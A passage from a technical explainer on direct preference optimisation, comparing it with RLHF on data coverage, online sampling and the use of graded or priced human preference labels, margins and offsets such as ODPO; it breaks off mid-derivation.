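A dataset contains a handful of responses to each prompt, but the policy can produce many others. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this problem with an example that has three possible answers. The reference policy produces answers 1 and 2 with probability one half each and never produces answer 3. The only label is that answer 1 beats answer 2.

The DPO loss on this pair falls to zero as the probability of answer 2 goes to zero, regardless of which other answers become more likely. The loss is zero for a policy that always gives answer 1, and also for one that gives answer 1 a tenth of the time and answer 3 the rest, although nobody has judged answer 3. RLHF would rule out the second policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for any response that the reference policy never produces.

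The problem remains even when the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, as the equivalence theorem requires. Suppose the reference policy gives answer 3 a probability of 1% and the other two answers 49.5% each, and 73 in 100 annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2. At β = 1, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever answer 1 is about 2.7 times as probable as answer 2, whether answer 3 has a probability of 1%, 50% or 90%.

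RLHF only partly avoids this problem. Its reward model must score answer 3, but the comparisons contain no information about that answer, so the score is an extrapolation. Suppose answer 1 has a reward of 1 and answer 2 a reward of 0. If the reward model gives answer 3 a score of 1, the best policy produces it 1.5% of the time, but if the reward model mistakenly gives it a 5, that rises to 45%.

Swamy and colleagues' theorem has no coverage condition because each policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the best policy for some reward model that fits the comparisons equally well. When coverage is poor, there are many such policies, and DPO and RLHF can reach different ones. RLHF's result depends on how its reward model extrapolates, while DPO's depends on how changing the network's parameters for one response affects other responses.

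Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to handle poor coverage in either method. In the 45% case, answer 3 is about 45 times as probable as under the reference policy. KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, 3.8, and the total KL is only 1.4. Averaging the ratio itself over the policy's responses gives a better warning. Huang and colleagues call this average the coverage coefficient, and here it is about 20, compared with 1 for a policy identical to the reference.

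The coefficient also determines how many comparisons a method needs. A method that marks down responses about which the data are uncertain can match a given good policy with a number of comparisons that depends on that policy's coefficient. For methods that don't do this, the number typically depends on the worst coefficient among all the policies the network can represent. Earlier theoretical work found this for PPO and DPO with a simple class of policies.

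The proposed correction, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with a function that also grows in proportion to the ratio, which penalizes moving far beyond the data much more heavily. Huang and colleagues prove that this gives the stronger guarantee if preferences follow Bradley-Terry. They also show that a more familiar safeguard, adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, does not give the same guarantee unless the policies satisfy a convexity condition that language models don't meet.

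The other main way to address poor coverage is to keep collecting comparisons of responses from the current policy. In *online* DPO, the policy generates new responses, a person or a model judges them, and training continues on the new pairs. Developers who do this in a few large rounds usually call it *iterative* DPO. A policy that put half its probability on answer 3 would soon generate it, the judge would compare it with answer 1, and the loss would then depend on answer 3's probability. However, human judgements are expensive, and using a reward model as the judge brings back the network that DPO was meant to remove.

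### Stopping before the minimum

The equivalence theorems compare DPO and reward-model training at the minimum of their losses, but a real run usually makes only one or two passes through the data. If every pair has one label and the network is large enough to fit them all, the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the reward gaps between preferred and rejected responses grow. The resulting policy then depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and β.

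Training longer wouldn't reliably make DPO match RLHF. Longer training weakens the restraint on the policy when the labels for a pair are unanimous, and in the example with A, B and C the problem remains even at the exact minimum of the loss. Optimisation also has side effects such as likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less probable.

### DPO against PPO

The DPO paper's experiments favoured DPO, though the only PPO model in its dialogue test was weak. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a later comparison on the same Helpful and Harmless dialogues, with GPT-4 as the judge. PPO's responses won 42% of the time, DPO's won 30%, and 28% were ties. Excluding ties, PPO won 58%. Much of the reversal probably comes from better PPO training, so neither result is strong evidence that one method is inherently better.

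Comparisons between DPO and PPO also change several things at once. PPO uses an explicit reward model and a critic, trains on responses sampled during training, and updates the policy by a different rule. A difference in win rates can't show which of these caused it.

### Fresh samples with the same loss

Swamy and colleagues removed most of these differences by using the DPO loss for both methods. The task was again to summarise Reddit posts, this time with Pythia models. They trained one policy by ordinary, offline DPO on human comparisons, and an explicit reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same supervised fine-tuned model.

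For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries became the preferred and rejected responses for a round of DPO. The settings and number of training steps were the same as in the offline run, so only the pairs differed.

Online DPO clearly beat offline DPO with GPT-4o as the judge, and its win rate stayed roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher when the team varied the amount of human data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, more than a second pass over the original data did. To check that the policy wasn't just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, the team calculated how well each policy fitted the human comparisons, with a penalty for drift from the reference policy. The online round improved this score too, so offline DPO had not found the best policy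 by that measure.

This is puzzling because the online runs used no additional human judgements. Their reward model learned about people's preferences only from the comparisons that offline DPO used directly. Sampling from the policy adds no information to those comparisons, and passing them through a reward model can lose some.

If extra samples simply made optimisation easier, more of them should help, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate. The researchers also tested whether reward models make better use of varied data by building a narrow dataset, in which all the summaries came from the supervised fine-tuned model and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online DPO still improved on the offline policy. Weak regularisation may contribute, but it's unlikely to account for the whole difference because online and offline DPO used the same regulariser here.

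### Why an explicit reward model may learn more

Part of the answer is that the explicit reward model predicted preferences better. Swamy and colleagues compared three ways of scoring a response, using networks of the same size trained on the same comparisons. The explicit reward model was the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by a model that summed the response's token log-probabilities without a reference policy, and then by DPO's implicit reward.

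Swamy and colleagues then used each model to choose the best of N summaries, some written by the supervised fine-tuned policy and some by the DPO policy. This is a harder test, because the summaries don't come from the same source as the human comparisons. As N grew, the three models ranked in the same order as they had on held-out pairs. Swamy and colleagues cite earlier work that also found that the implicit reward generalises less well to unfamiliar responses.

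Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. An explicit reward model scores a finished response, while a policy must choose each token by accounting for every way the response could continue. The policy's log-probabilities therefore encode much more than the quality of the final text. DPO trains the network to learn these log-probabilities directly from the comparisons, whereas RLHF first learns the simpler reward model and then uses reinforcement learning to find the policy it implies. In effect, RLHF searches only among policies that are best for some fairly simple reward.

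If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The team tested this on two tasks. In the first, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which leaves almost no future tokens to plan for, and online DPO gained at most about one percentage point. In the second, the team replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written summary. A reward model would need to have learned the human summary for each post to judge by this measure, and a policy that had learned it could write it out. Online DPO gave no improvement on this task.

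Both predictions were risky and came true, which is good evidence for the account. The remaining doubt is whether networks learn simpler functions from fewer examples. The argument depends on this because the policy and the reward model have nearly the same architecture. It has been widely observed in neural networks, but nobody has proved it in general. The account also implies that the difference should vanish with unlimited data, but in these experiments it stayed about the same as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the dataset still being far too small. All of this evidence comes from variants of one summarisation task with small models.

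A developer who collects human judgements on new responses gains information and improves coverage. If a reward model scores the new responses instead, the labels add no information, but this evidence suggests that training on them can still transfer to the policy something the reward model learned and offline DPO missed.

### Where DPO fits in current training

DPO-trained models such as Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 came out in 2024. Developers have since turned to online reinforcement learning for reasoning models, and Swamy and colleagues give OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples.

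Much of this training uses neither comparisons nor a learned reward model. Zeng and colleagues describe using a program called a verifier to provide the reward for problems with a definite answer. The verifier checks a mathematical answer against the known solution, or runs code on test cases. One reproduction of DeepSeek-R1 awards 2 points for a correct answer, −1.5 for an incorrect one and −2 for one that is missing or unreadable, and adds or subtracts a point for format. DeepSeek optimised its rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need PPO's critic because it generates several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

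Preference training is still useful after this stage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained only on rule-based rewards, tended to mix languages and wrote poorly. For R1, DeepSeek added supervised and preference-based training at the end to improve the writing. No program can check whether a reply to a professor is polite enough, so developers still need people's judgements of such qualities, or a model's imitation of them. They can use those judgements in DPO or in an explicit reward model. Zeng and colleagues favour reinforcement learning, which they consider necessary for getting the best performance from a model, and suggest online DPO as a way round the problems of a fixed dataset.

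## What a binary comparison leaves out and what a grade adds

DPO and reward-model training usually receive people's judgements as a list of winners and losers, and both interpret the list with the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers often call this set-up binary, a word that covers three assumptions:

- Only two outcomes are possible: A wins or B wins.
- The chance of each outcome depends only on the gap between the two rewards.
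- The random errors in people's judgements have the same scale for every prompt.

A method can drop any one of these and keep the others.

Ties are common, and they violate the assumption that a comparison has only two outcomes. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports ties in 29.4% of a published set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Some extensions of Bradley-Terry add a tie as a possible outcome without changing the rest of the model.

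The assumption about gaps hides the absolute level of the rewards and also ties the strength of a preference to how much people agree on it. In the model, a larger gap always means a more lopsided vote, and vice versa.

That link depends on the errors having the same scale everywhere, which is doubtful. If a prompt is vague, annotators guess differently at what the user wanted, and their picks scatter more. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write this as

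P(A preferred to B) = σ( (r_A − r_B) / q(x) )

where q(x) is a positive number that measures the noise for prompt x. A gap of 1 with q = 1 and a gap of 3 with q = 3 both give a 73% win rate. Multiplying a prompt's rewards and its q by the same factor never changes the probabilities, so comparisons reveal only the ratio of the two. Standard DPO sets q to 1 for every prompt and would read both gaps as 1. Some newer losses estimate q instead.

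### What repeated picks reveal

A single win doesn't show how strong a preference is, but a win rate does. For example, a 73% win rate implies a reward gap of about 1. Even with 100 judgements, the 95% interval for that gap is still wide, from roughly 0.55 to 1.45.

With five annotators, the estimate is hardly usable. If the true win rate is 73%, the most likely result is four votes to one, which implies a gap of 1.39. But there is a 28% chance of three to two, which implies a gap of 0.41, and a 21% chance of five to zero, which implies an infinite gap. Most datasets have fewer than five votes per pair. Khorasani and colleagues note that datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt.

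When each pair is judged only once, a model can learn the strength of a preference only by pooling similar pairs. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, each with a different prompt and each comparing a polite email draft with a rude one, and the polite draft wins 95 times. A network that recognises politeness will fit these labels best by giving polite drafts a log-odds advantage of about 2.9. This works if the network groups the right pairs together. Even then, it learns how often politeness wins on average, across both emails where rudeness would be a disaster and emails where nobody would mind.

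### Datasets that record strength

Annotators can also state directly how strongly they prefer one response to another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta used four labels for Llama 2, a 2023 chat model: significantly better, better, slightly better and negligibly better. Meta collected over a million comparisons.

NVIDIA has published three related datasets with human labels. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated single responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer2-Preference added direct comparisons of the same responses, on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better). The grade k is the absolute value of this number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scale for a larger collection that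 includes science, programming and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part.

In UltraFeedback, a dataset used in many DPO experiments, GPT-4 scores each response on qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. The overall score is a weighted combination of these scores.

| Dataset | Size | Label | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Over 1 million pairs | Four grades | People |
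| HelpSteer2 | 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts | 0 to 4 on five qualities | People |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 pairs | −3 to +3 without 0 | People |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | −3 to +3 without 0 | People |
| UltraFeedback | 383,000 pairs | A score for each response | GPT-4 |

NVIDIA left zero out of the −3 to +3 scale to discourage annotators from giving neutral grades. Three to five people judged each pair, though, and averaging and rounding their grades still gave 22% of the HelpSteer2-Preference pairs a grade of 0. The team excluded these pairs from training.

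### Pairs that a winner describes badly

Guo and colleagues give an example from UltraFeedback in which two answers to a question about the dancer Ninette de Valois contain nearly the same facts. GPT-4 scored both 8.5, but the version of the dataset that most people use for DPO requires a winner and marks one as preferred. That answer differs from the other mainly in its word order and in a closing line that claims 95% confidence. DPO treats this pair like any other and keeps pushing up the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. A model could learn from it to announce its confidence.

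Pairs with equal scores make up 17.0% of UltraFeedback and 12.1% of the version with winners. Not all of them are true ties, because equal scores can reflect a coarse scale, as they often did in HelpSteer2-Preference. Conversely, 7.4% of the pairs in that dataset show no overall preference even though their scores differ by at least one point.

The DPO loss does not distinguish a slight win from an overwhelming one, which matters when the network can't satisfy every pair at once. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 validation pairs through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. In effect, training improved some pairs at the expense of others, with no information about which ones mattered most.

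A grade of how strongly one response is preferred still doesn't show how good each response is individually. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, point out that the right treatment of a pair depends on this. The model should imitate both responses if both are good and unlearn both if both are bad. Raising one and lowering the other makes sense only if one is good and the other poor. Two excellent replies to the professor might score 5 and 4, and two terrible ones 2 and 1. An annotator could reasonably call the preference slight in both pairs, and the rating gap is 1 in each, so only the separate scores can distinguish them. HelpSteer annotators could mark the worst cases "neither response is valid", but the researchers removed those judgements instead of training on them.

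Annotators can also hold strong, opposite views. Suppose four people compare a blunt reply with a gentle one and record −3, −3, +3 and +3. The average is 0, the same as for −1, −1, +1 and +1, where nobody feels strongly. To deal with this, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar grades for each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference and discarded the pair if those three spread over more than two points. This rule removes the four-person example, because any three of its grades include both a −3 and a +3. But if a fifth annotator records +3, the three most similar grades are all +3, and the pair enters the dataset as a unanimous "much better" even though two of the five people thought the opposite.

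### What a grade measures

An annotator who chooses "much better" might be reporting how much better the response is, how sure they are of their choice, or how many other people they expect to agree. These can differ, as three invented pairs show.

| Pair | Difference in quality | Annotator's confidence | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same reply with and without a spelling error | Small | High | High |
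| Two replies that give different doses of a medicine, which the annotator can't check | Large | Low | Low |
| A blunt reply and a gentle one, judged by someone who strongly prefers bluntness | Large | High | Low |

Under a Bradley-Terry model with a constant noise scale, the difference in quality between two responses and the agreement among annotators rise together, so it hardly matters which one a grade measures. The distinction matters a great deal for the choice of loss, though. If a grade measures the difference in quality, it is natural to require a larger reward gap for a higher grade. If it measures agreement, it should become a target probability, which is the basis of another family of losses.

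The wording of the labels supports the quality reading, since "much better" describes the responses. HelpSteer2-Preference also provides some evidence for it, as the signed grade and the difference in helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.90. The scores differ by 3 or 4 for 93.4% of the strongest preferences, and by 1 for 58.0% of slight preferences. However, the same annotators scored the two responses just before comparing them, and probably tried to be consistent. The correlation also uses averages from which the team had already removed outliers.

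Other labels combine these meanings. Afsharrad and colleagues use the middle level of their scale both for responses that are about equal and for cases where the annotator can't decide. The pair with two different doses would get the same label as pairs where the choice makes no difference.

Within one dataset, the same grade may also represent a larger difference between responses in one part than in another. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the grades for general, science and programming prompts cluster around −2 and +2, while those for prompts in languages other than English cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two annotation companies may have trained their staff differently, or that the prompts in other languages were easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. Neither explanation is enough alone, because the programming prompts also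 came from ShareGPT, and Scale AI, which graded them, had also graded HelpSteer2-Preference, where the grades cluster around 0.

### Order and spacing

The grades "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" form an *ordinal* scale, which means that only their order carries information. On an *interval* scale, equal steps also represent equal amounts. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30. A *ratio* scale also has a meaningful zero, so it makes sense to say that one thing is twice as long as another.

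Coding the grades as 1, 2 and 3 or as 1, 2 and 10 preserves their order, but the choice of numbers matters once someone does arithmetic with them. Suppose three annotators all grade one pair "better", while another pair gets two votes for "slightly better" and one for "significantly better". With the codes 1, 2 and 3, the averages are 2 and 1.67, so the first pair has the stronger preference. With 1, 2 and 10, the averages are 2 and 4, so the second pair does. Averaging therefore assumes an interval scale. Multiplying a pair's loss by its grade k, from 1 to 3, assumes more, because it treats a significant improvement as worth exactly three slight ones.

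The HelpSteer filter rests on a similar assumption. On its scale, which has no zero, −1 and +1 are 2 apart, as are +1 and +3. The filter therefore treats two people who disagree about which response is better the same as two who agree on that but differ over how much better it is.

Numerical scores don't by themselves show how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum observe that a response scored 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully one fifth as good as a response scored 5 out of 5.

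Because people also use rating scales differently, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, suggest showing an annotator two judged pairs, possibly from different prompts, and asking which has the bigger gap between winner and loser. Each answer is still a binary choice, but it ranks two gaps by size, and many answers together can narrow down the gaps' relative sizes without anyone giving a number. Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier research in which comparative judgements were more reliable than rating scales, but they haven't yet shown that this holds for comparisons of pairs, because they simulated the annotators with UltraFeedback's scores.

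### How far annotators agree on strength

The HelpSteer papers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They use a version that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between −3 and +3 lowers kappa far more than one between +2 and +3.

| Labels | Before filtering | Final data |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores | 0.465 | 0.791 |
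| HelpSteer2-Preference, −3 to +3 | 0.489 | 0.878 |

Before filtering, agreement was moderate for both kinds of label. Agreement on the preference grades rose because the team kept only the three closest grades for each pair, then dropped pairs with a wide spread or an average of 0. These steps raise kappa almost automatically, because they remove disagreement. For the helpfulness scores, the team also clarified its guidelines and excluded unreliable annotators. It discarded about half of all annotations. HelpSteer3-Preference reaches a kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering.

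These high values are weaker evidence about strength than they appear, because kappa combines agreement on the winner with agreement on the grade. Suppose two annotators always pick the same winner, with either response equally likely to win, and then choose 1, 2 or 3 at random. They would agree about strength only by chance, yet their weighted kappa would be 0.86, or 0.77 if the step from −1 to +1 counts as one point instead of two. The final HelpSteer values are only a little higher. A better test would compare the grades of annotators who chose the same winner.

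Labels can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. A single model like GPT-4 can apply its standard more consistently than a thousand people can, but Wang and colleagues report that it picks the better response only 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, and tends to favour its own writing.

### The argument for cardinal feedback

Whitfill and Slocum think that labels that record only which response won are the wrong kind of data for training a model. They want *cardinal* feedback, meaning numbers whose sizes can be compared across prompts. Their argument has four steps.

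The goal is to find the best model overall rather than the best response to one prompt. One assumption is that the developer has a consistent ranking of all possible models. Another, called independence, is that mixing two models with the same third model doesn't change which of the two the developer prefers. Under these conditions, the value of a model is the sum of the values of its responses across prompts. These assumptions are standard in economics, but a developer could reasonably reject them, for example by judging a model by its worst response instead of the sum.

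The next step in the argument is that improving some responses makes others worse. If a model could give the best response to every prompt, knowing which response won each comparison would be enough. The loss rose on 27% of pairs during DPO training, which supports this tradeoff but doesn't fully establish it, because a higher loss on a pair doesn't necessarily mean the model now writes a worse response to that prompt.

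The central step is an impossibility theorem. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better style on two others. One developer values the correction at 100 and each improvement in style at 0.2, and so should choose A. Another developer values all three at 1, and so should choose B. Both developers would record the same winner on every prompt, so their datasets are identical. An algorithm that is given only the winners must produce the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because the developers would still agree on every winner.

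The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that ordinal data can't work. It assumes that every label matches the developer's true preference. Bradley-Terry infers the strength of a preference from how often labelers err, so if people's choices followed the model with the same noise scale on every prompt, enough repeated labels would reveal the size of every gap. The theorem also covers only comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. A developer could compare whole models directly, or say which of two improvements on different prompts matters more, as in the method of Chittepu and colleagues. These judgements are also ordinal, and they contain the information that same-prompt comparisons leave out.

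Whitfill and Slocum therefore also need to show that win rates are a poor measure of importance. They compare correcting a spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so Bradley-Terry assigns both corrections about the same large reward gap. This is their most persuasive point. Because the noise scale q(x) depends on the prompt, we can't tell from the winners alone how the rewards on one prompt compare in size with those on another. A developer needs to know this when a gain on one prompt means a loss on another.

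### Putting a price on an improvement

To address this, Whitfill and Slocum had five labelers compare over 25,000 pairs of responses and state the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. In some cases, the labelers instead valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. This took about 6–10% longer than only picking the better response. The resulting values look sensible. One labeler gave a value of 6.34 to getting a proper answer about data structures instead of a response that contained only a spreadsheet error message. A slightly more informative description of the nuclear family got 0.13.

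Money is on a ratio scale, but using it requires assumptions. An extra dollar must be worth the same to a labeler whatever the response and, since nobody actually paid, the amounts labelers state must match what they would really pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no major difference between stated and real payments. They also adjust for labelers who name larger sums by dividing each labeler's values by the standard deviation of those values. This treats the labelers as caring equally on average, which the theory doesn't establish. The theory concerns the developer's preferences, but the dollar values come from five hired labelers, whose "congruence" on a small shared set was only about 67%. Whitfill and Slocum don't explain what that figure measures.

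To check whether Bradley-Terry already captures preference strength, Whitfill and Slocum compared standard DPO with a version trained to match the stated prices. On new pairs, the second model's squared error in predicting the prices was 56% smaller. This is good evidence that the prices aren't just noise, but weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry, since only one of the two models had trained on prices. They also cite the fact that the prices across all pairs don't follow a logistic distribution. But Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic distribution only for the errors in judging a pair. The true gaps can vary from pair to pair in any way, so the prices as a whole needn't be logistic.

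A small experiment tests the main argument more directly by comparing two policies that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeler could say which was better overall. In 401 trials, a method using prices favoured the labeler's choice 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials, where the price-based method was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%, with both counted as right if the labeler was indifferent. Knowing only which response won on each prompt was usually enough here. Prices helped in the minority of cases where the policy that won on more prompts wasn't the better one.

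A three-step grade provides some of the information that prices do. If annotators use the steps the same way for every prompt, the developer who cares most about the medical error would record a 3 for that correction and a 1 for each improvement in style, while the other developer would give all three the same grade. Their datasets would differ, and an algorithm could choose a different model for each. But the grades don't determine whether one significant improvement is worth two slight ones or two hundred, so a loss that uses them has to get that ratio from somewhere else.

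## Grades as margins or weights

The simplest way to put a three-step grade into the DPO loss is to use k itself as a number. It can go inside the logistic function, as a margin subtracted from the implicit reward gap:

loss = −log σ(s − k)

Or it can go in front of the loss, as a weight:

loss = −k × log σ(s)

A margin changes the gap at which the loss becomes small. Under standard DPO, a pair with s = 0.5 has a loss of 0.474. With a margin of 3, the loss doesn't fall to 0.474 until s reaches 3.5. A weight changes how much a pair counts relative to the others, so a pair with a weight of 3 has the same effect as three copies of itself.

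The table applies both to the running example, where s = 0.5. The gradient weight is again the strength of the push on s.

| Label | Loss with margin k | Gradient weight with margin k | Loss with weight k | Gradient weight with weight k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win only (standard DPO) | 0.474 | 0.378 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Slightly better (k = 1) | 0.974 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Better (k = 2) | 1.701 | 0.818 | 0.948 | 0.755 |
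| Significantly better (k = 3) | 2.579 | 0.924 | 1.422 | 1.133 |

Margins and weights also act at different times. When training starts, every s is 0, and margins of 1, 2 and 3 give gradient weights of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.5 under standard DPO. Margins therefore increase the gradient weight of every pair at first but barely separate the grades. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 separate them more, with initial gradient weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The effect of margins lasts longer. At s = 5, a margin of 3 still gives a gradient weight of 0.119, while a weight of 3 gives only 0.020.

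If an annotator marks the wrong response as significantly better, a loss weight of 3 can raise that pair's gradient weight to nearly 3. The maximum is 1 in standard DPO, and adding a margin doesn't raise it.

The practical size of a margin depends on β because the margin is in units of implicit reward. At β = 0.1, meeting a margin of 3 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 30, but in the running example they differ by 5. At β = 0.5, they would need to differ by only 6.

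### From reward models to DPO

Both uses of grades come from reward modelling. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference between the two reward scores. Afsharrad and colleagues give one set of margins that Meta tried: 3 for significantly better, 2 for better, 1 for slightly better and 0 for negligibly better. According to Chittepu and colleagues, Meta found that the margin could make its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses differed clearly. The HelpSteer2-Preference team instead multiplied the loss by the grade. It called this a scaled Bradley-Terry loss and found that it worked better than the margin.

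Afsharrad and colleagues object that neither loss comes from a model of how people assign grades. The Bradley-Terry model gives no reason to choose a margin of 3 rather than 30 for "significantly better", and a developer who adds a grade to the scale has to choose the numbers again.

Either method can be used in DPO simply by replacing the difference in reward scores with s, but a margin then affects the policy more directly. If a margin widens the gaps between a separate reward model's scores, the developer can partly compensate by raising β before training the policy. In DPO, the gap is computed from the policy itself, so widening it moves the policy further from the reference.

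Other methods use margins or weights with different kinds of labels. RDPO, a loss for numerical ratings, has the form of a margin loss. LiPO, a 2024 method for ranked lists of responses, compares the responses in a list two at a time and weights each pair. The weight increases with the difference between the two responses' labels. It also depends on where the policy currently ranks the two responses, so it can change during training.

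### An offset derived from random errors

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) derive the margin probabilistically in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. They call the margin an offset, written Δ, and their method ODPO.

The derivation starts from the account of Bradley-Terry in which a judge perceives each response's reward plus a random error. Let R_w be the implicit reward of the preferred response plus a standard Gumbel error, and R_l the same for the rejected response, with an independent error. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, so R_w − R_l has a logistic distribution centred on s. The probability that this perceived gap exceeds Δ is therefore

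P(R_w − R_l > Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ − s) = σ(s − Δ)

With Δ = 0, this is the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred response wins. Taking the negative logarithm gives the ODPO loss, −log σ(s − Δ). (The proof gives the variance of the logistic distribution as 1. The variance is actually π²/3, or about 3.3, and it is the scale that equals 1, but the result is still correct.)

The algebra gives the probability that the perceived gap exceeds Δ, but an annotator who chooses "slightly better" reports that the gap falls within a range. Suppose annotators use this grade when they perceive a gap between 1 and 2. In the running example, the perceived gap exceeds 1 with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.378 and exceeds 2 with probability σ(−1.5) = 0.182, so the probability of the grade is the difference, 0.195. ODPO with an offset of 1 would instead maximise the probability that the gap exceeds 1, which includes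 all the cases where the annotator would have chosen a higher grade.

Khorasani and colleagues point out that these probabilities don't cover every outcome either. The probability that the rejected response leads by more than 1 is σ(−1.5) = 0.182. Together with the 0.378 for the preferred response, this makes 0.56. The remaining 0.44 is the probability that the perceived gap is too small to count in either direction, and the loss has no term for that case.

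The ODPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so it never penalises a gap for being too large. An ordinal model can. If annotators always call A slightly better than B, the model gives that grade the highest probability at a moderate gap, because a very large one would make "significantly better" more likely. When the offset is positive, ODPO also pushes harder than standard DPO to widen the gap for a slight preference. In an ordinal model, only the highest grade has no upper limit on the gap, so only that grade gives a margin loss.

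### Choosing the offset

Amini and colleagues set the offset to

Δ = α × f(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected response)

where f is an increasing function and α controls how strongly the offset applies. In most experiments, they used the natural logarithm for f and set α to 1. Writing d for the difference in scores, the loss then simplifies to

loss = log(1 + d × exp(−s))

The logarithm of d is negative when d is below 1, so the method doesn't always require a larger gap than DPO. At the start of training, the gradient weight is d/(1 + d), which is 0.67 for a score difference of 2, 0.5 for a difference of 1, and 0.01 for a difference of 0.01. For small differences, the logarithmic offset works almost like a weight proportional to d, so near-ties have very little effect.

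This matters in the sentiment experiment, which repeated the film-review task from the DPO paper and used a sentiment classifier to supply the scores. Reviews classified as negative received rewards between 0 and 0.5, and those classified as positive received rewards between 1.5 and 2. Pairs with the same sentiment therefore had an offset of −0.69 or lower, while pairs with opposite sentiments had an offset between 0 and 0.69. Compared with DPO, the method pushed slightly harder on pairs with opposite sentiments and much less on the others.

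The researchers trained both methods with 14 values of β and sampled twice from each model. They then identified the Pareto frontier, the set of results that no other result beat on both sentiment and KL. ODPO produced all of the frontier results with 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, and 66% with 7,500.

At β = 0.5, ODPO's average reward was 0.76 with 5,000 pairs, compared with 0.72 for DPO. With 10,000 pairs, ODPO averaged 0.89 and DPO 0.86. ODPO's average KL was also lower in both cases. Requiring larger gaps alone would tend to move the model further from the reference model, so a plausible reason for the lower KL is that ODPO separates near-tied responses less strongly.

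An ablation of f supports this explanation. With the plain score difference as the offset, which is always positive, the model reached a reward of 0.8 at a KL divergence of about 1, compared with about 0.4 when the offset was the logarithm of the difference. Both versions beat DPO, so relaxing the required margin for near-ties can't explain the whole gain.

In a test with 7,500 pairs and β = 0.5, larger values of α gave higher rewards but also more drift. Since α = 0 is standard DPO, this suggests that ODPO should drift further than DPO. Yet in the direct comparison at the same settings, ODPO drifted less, with an average KL of 3.09 compared with 4.13 for DPO. The confidence intervals for these averages overlap, so the effect of α on drift may be too noisy to determine from a few runs.

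In the toxicity experiment, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo continued prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 training pairs, DPO left toxicity almost unchanged, while ODPO cut it nearly in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came much closer to ODPO, and ODPO's share of the Pareto frontier fell to 57%.

Only the summarisation experiment used human grades. People had rated summaries of Reddit posts on a seven-point scale, and the offset was the logarithm of the difference between two ratings. A difference of 1 gave an offset of 0, which is standard DPO, and the largest possible difference, 6, gave an offset of 1.79. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 100 test posts with summaries written by people. ODPO's average win rate was higher than DPO's at all five sampling temperatures, but the difference was significant at only two.

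When GPT-4 compared the two methods directly, ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. With 100 posts, a win rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so only the 62% clearly differs from an even split. The evidence for ODPO is therefore much stronger when a classifier supplies exact scores than when people supply ratings.

### What a margin does with unlimited data

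With enough labels, standard DPO recovers the true reward gap if people choose as Bradley-Terry assumes. A margin changes where training ends.

Suppose that response A is better than response B by a true gap g, so A wins a share σ(g) of the comparisons. Let s be A's implicit reward minus B's, whichever response wins. If the loss subtracts a margin m from the lead of whichever response wins, the average loss is

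σ(g) × log(1 + exp(m − s)) + σ(−g) × log(1 + exp(m + s))

The first term covers A's wins and the second covers B's. Setting the derivative to zero gives

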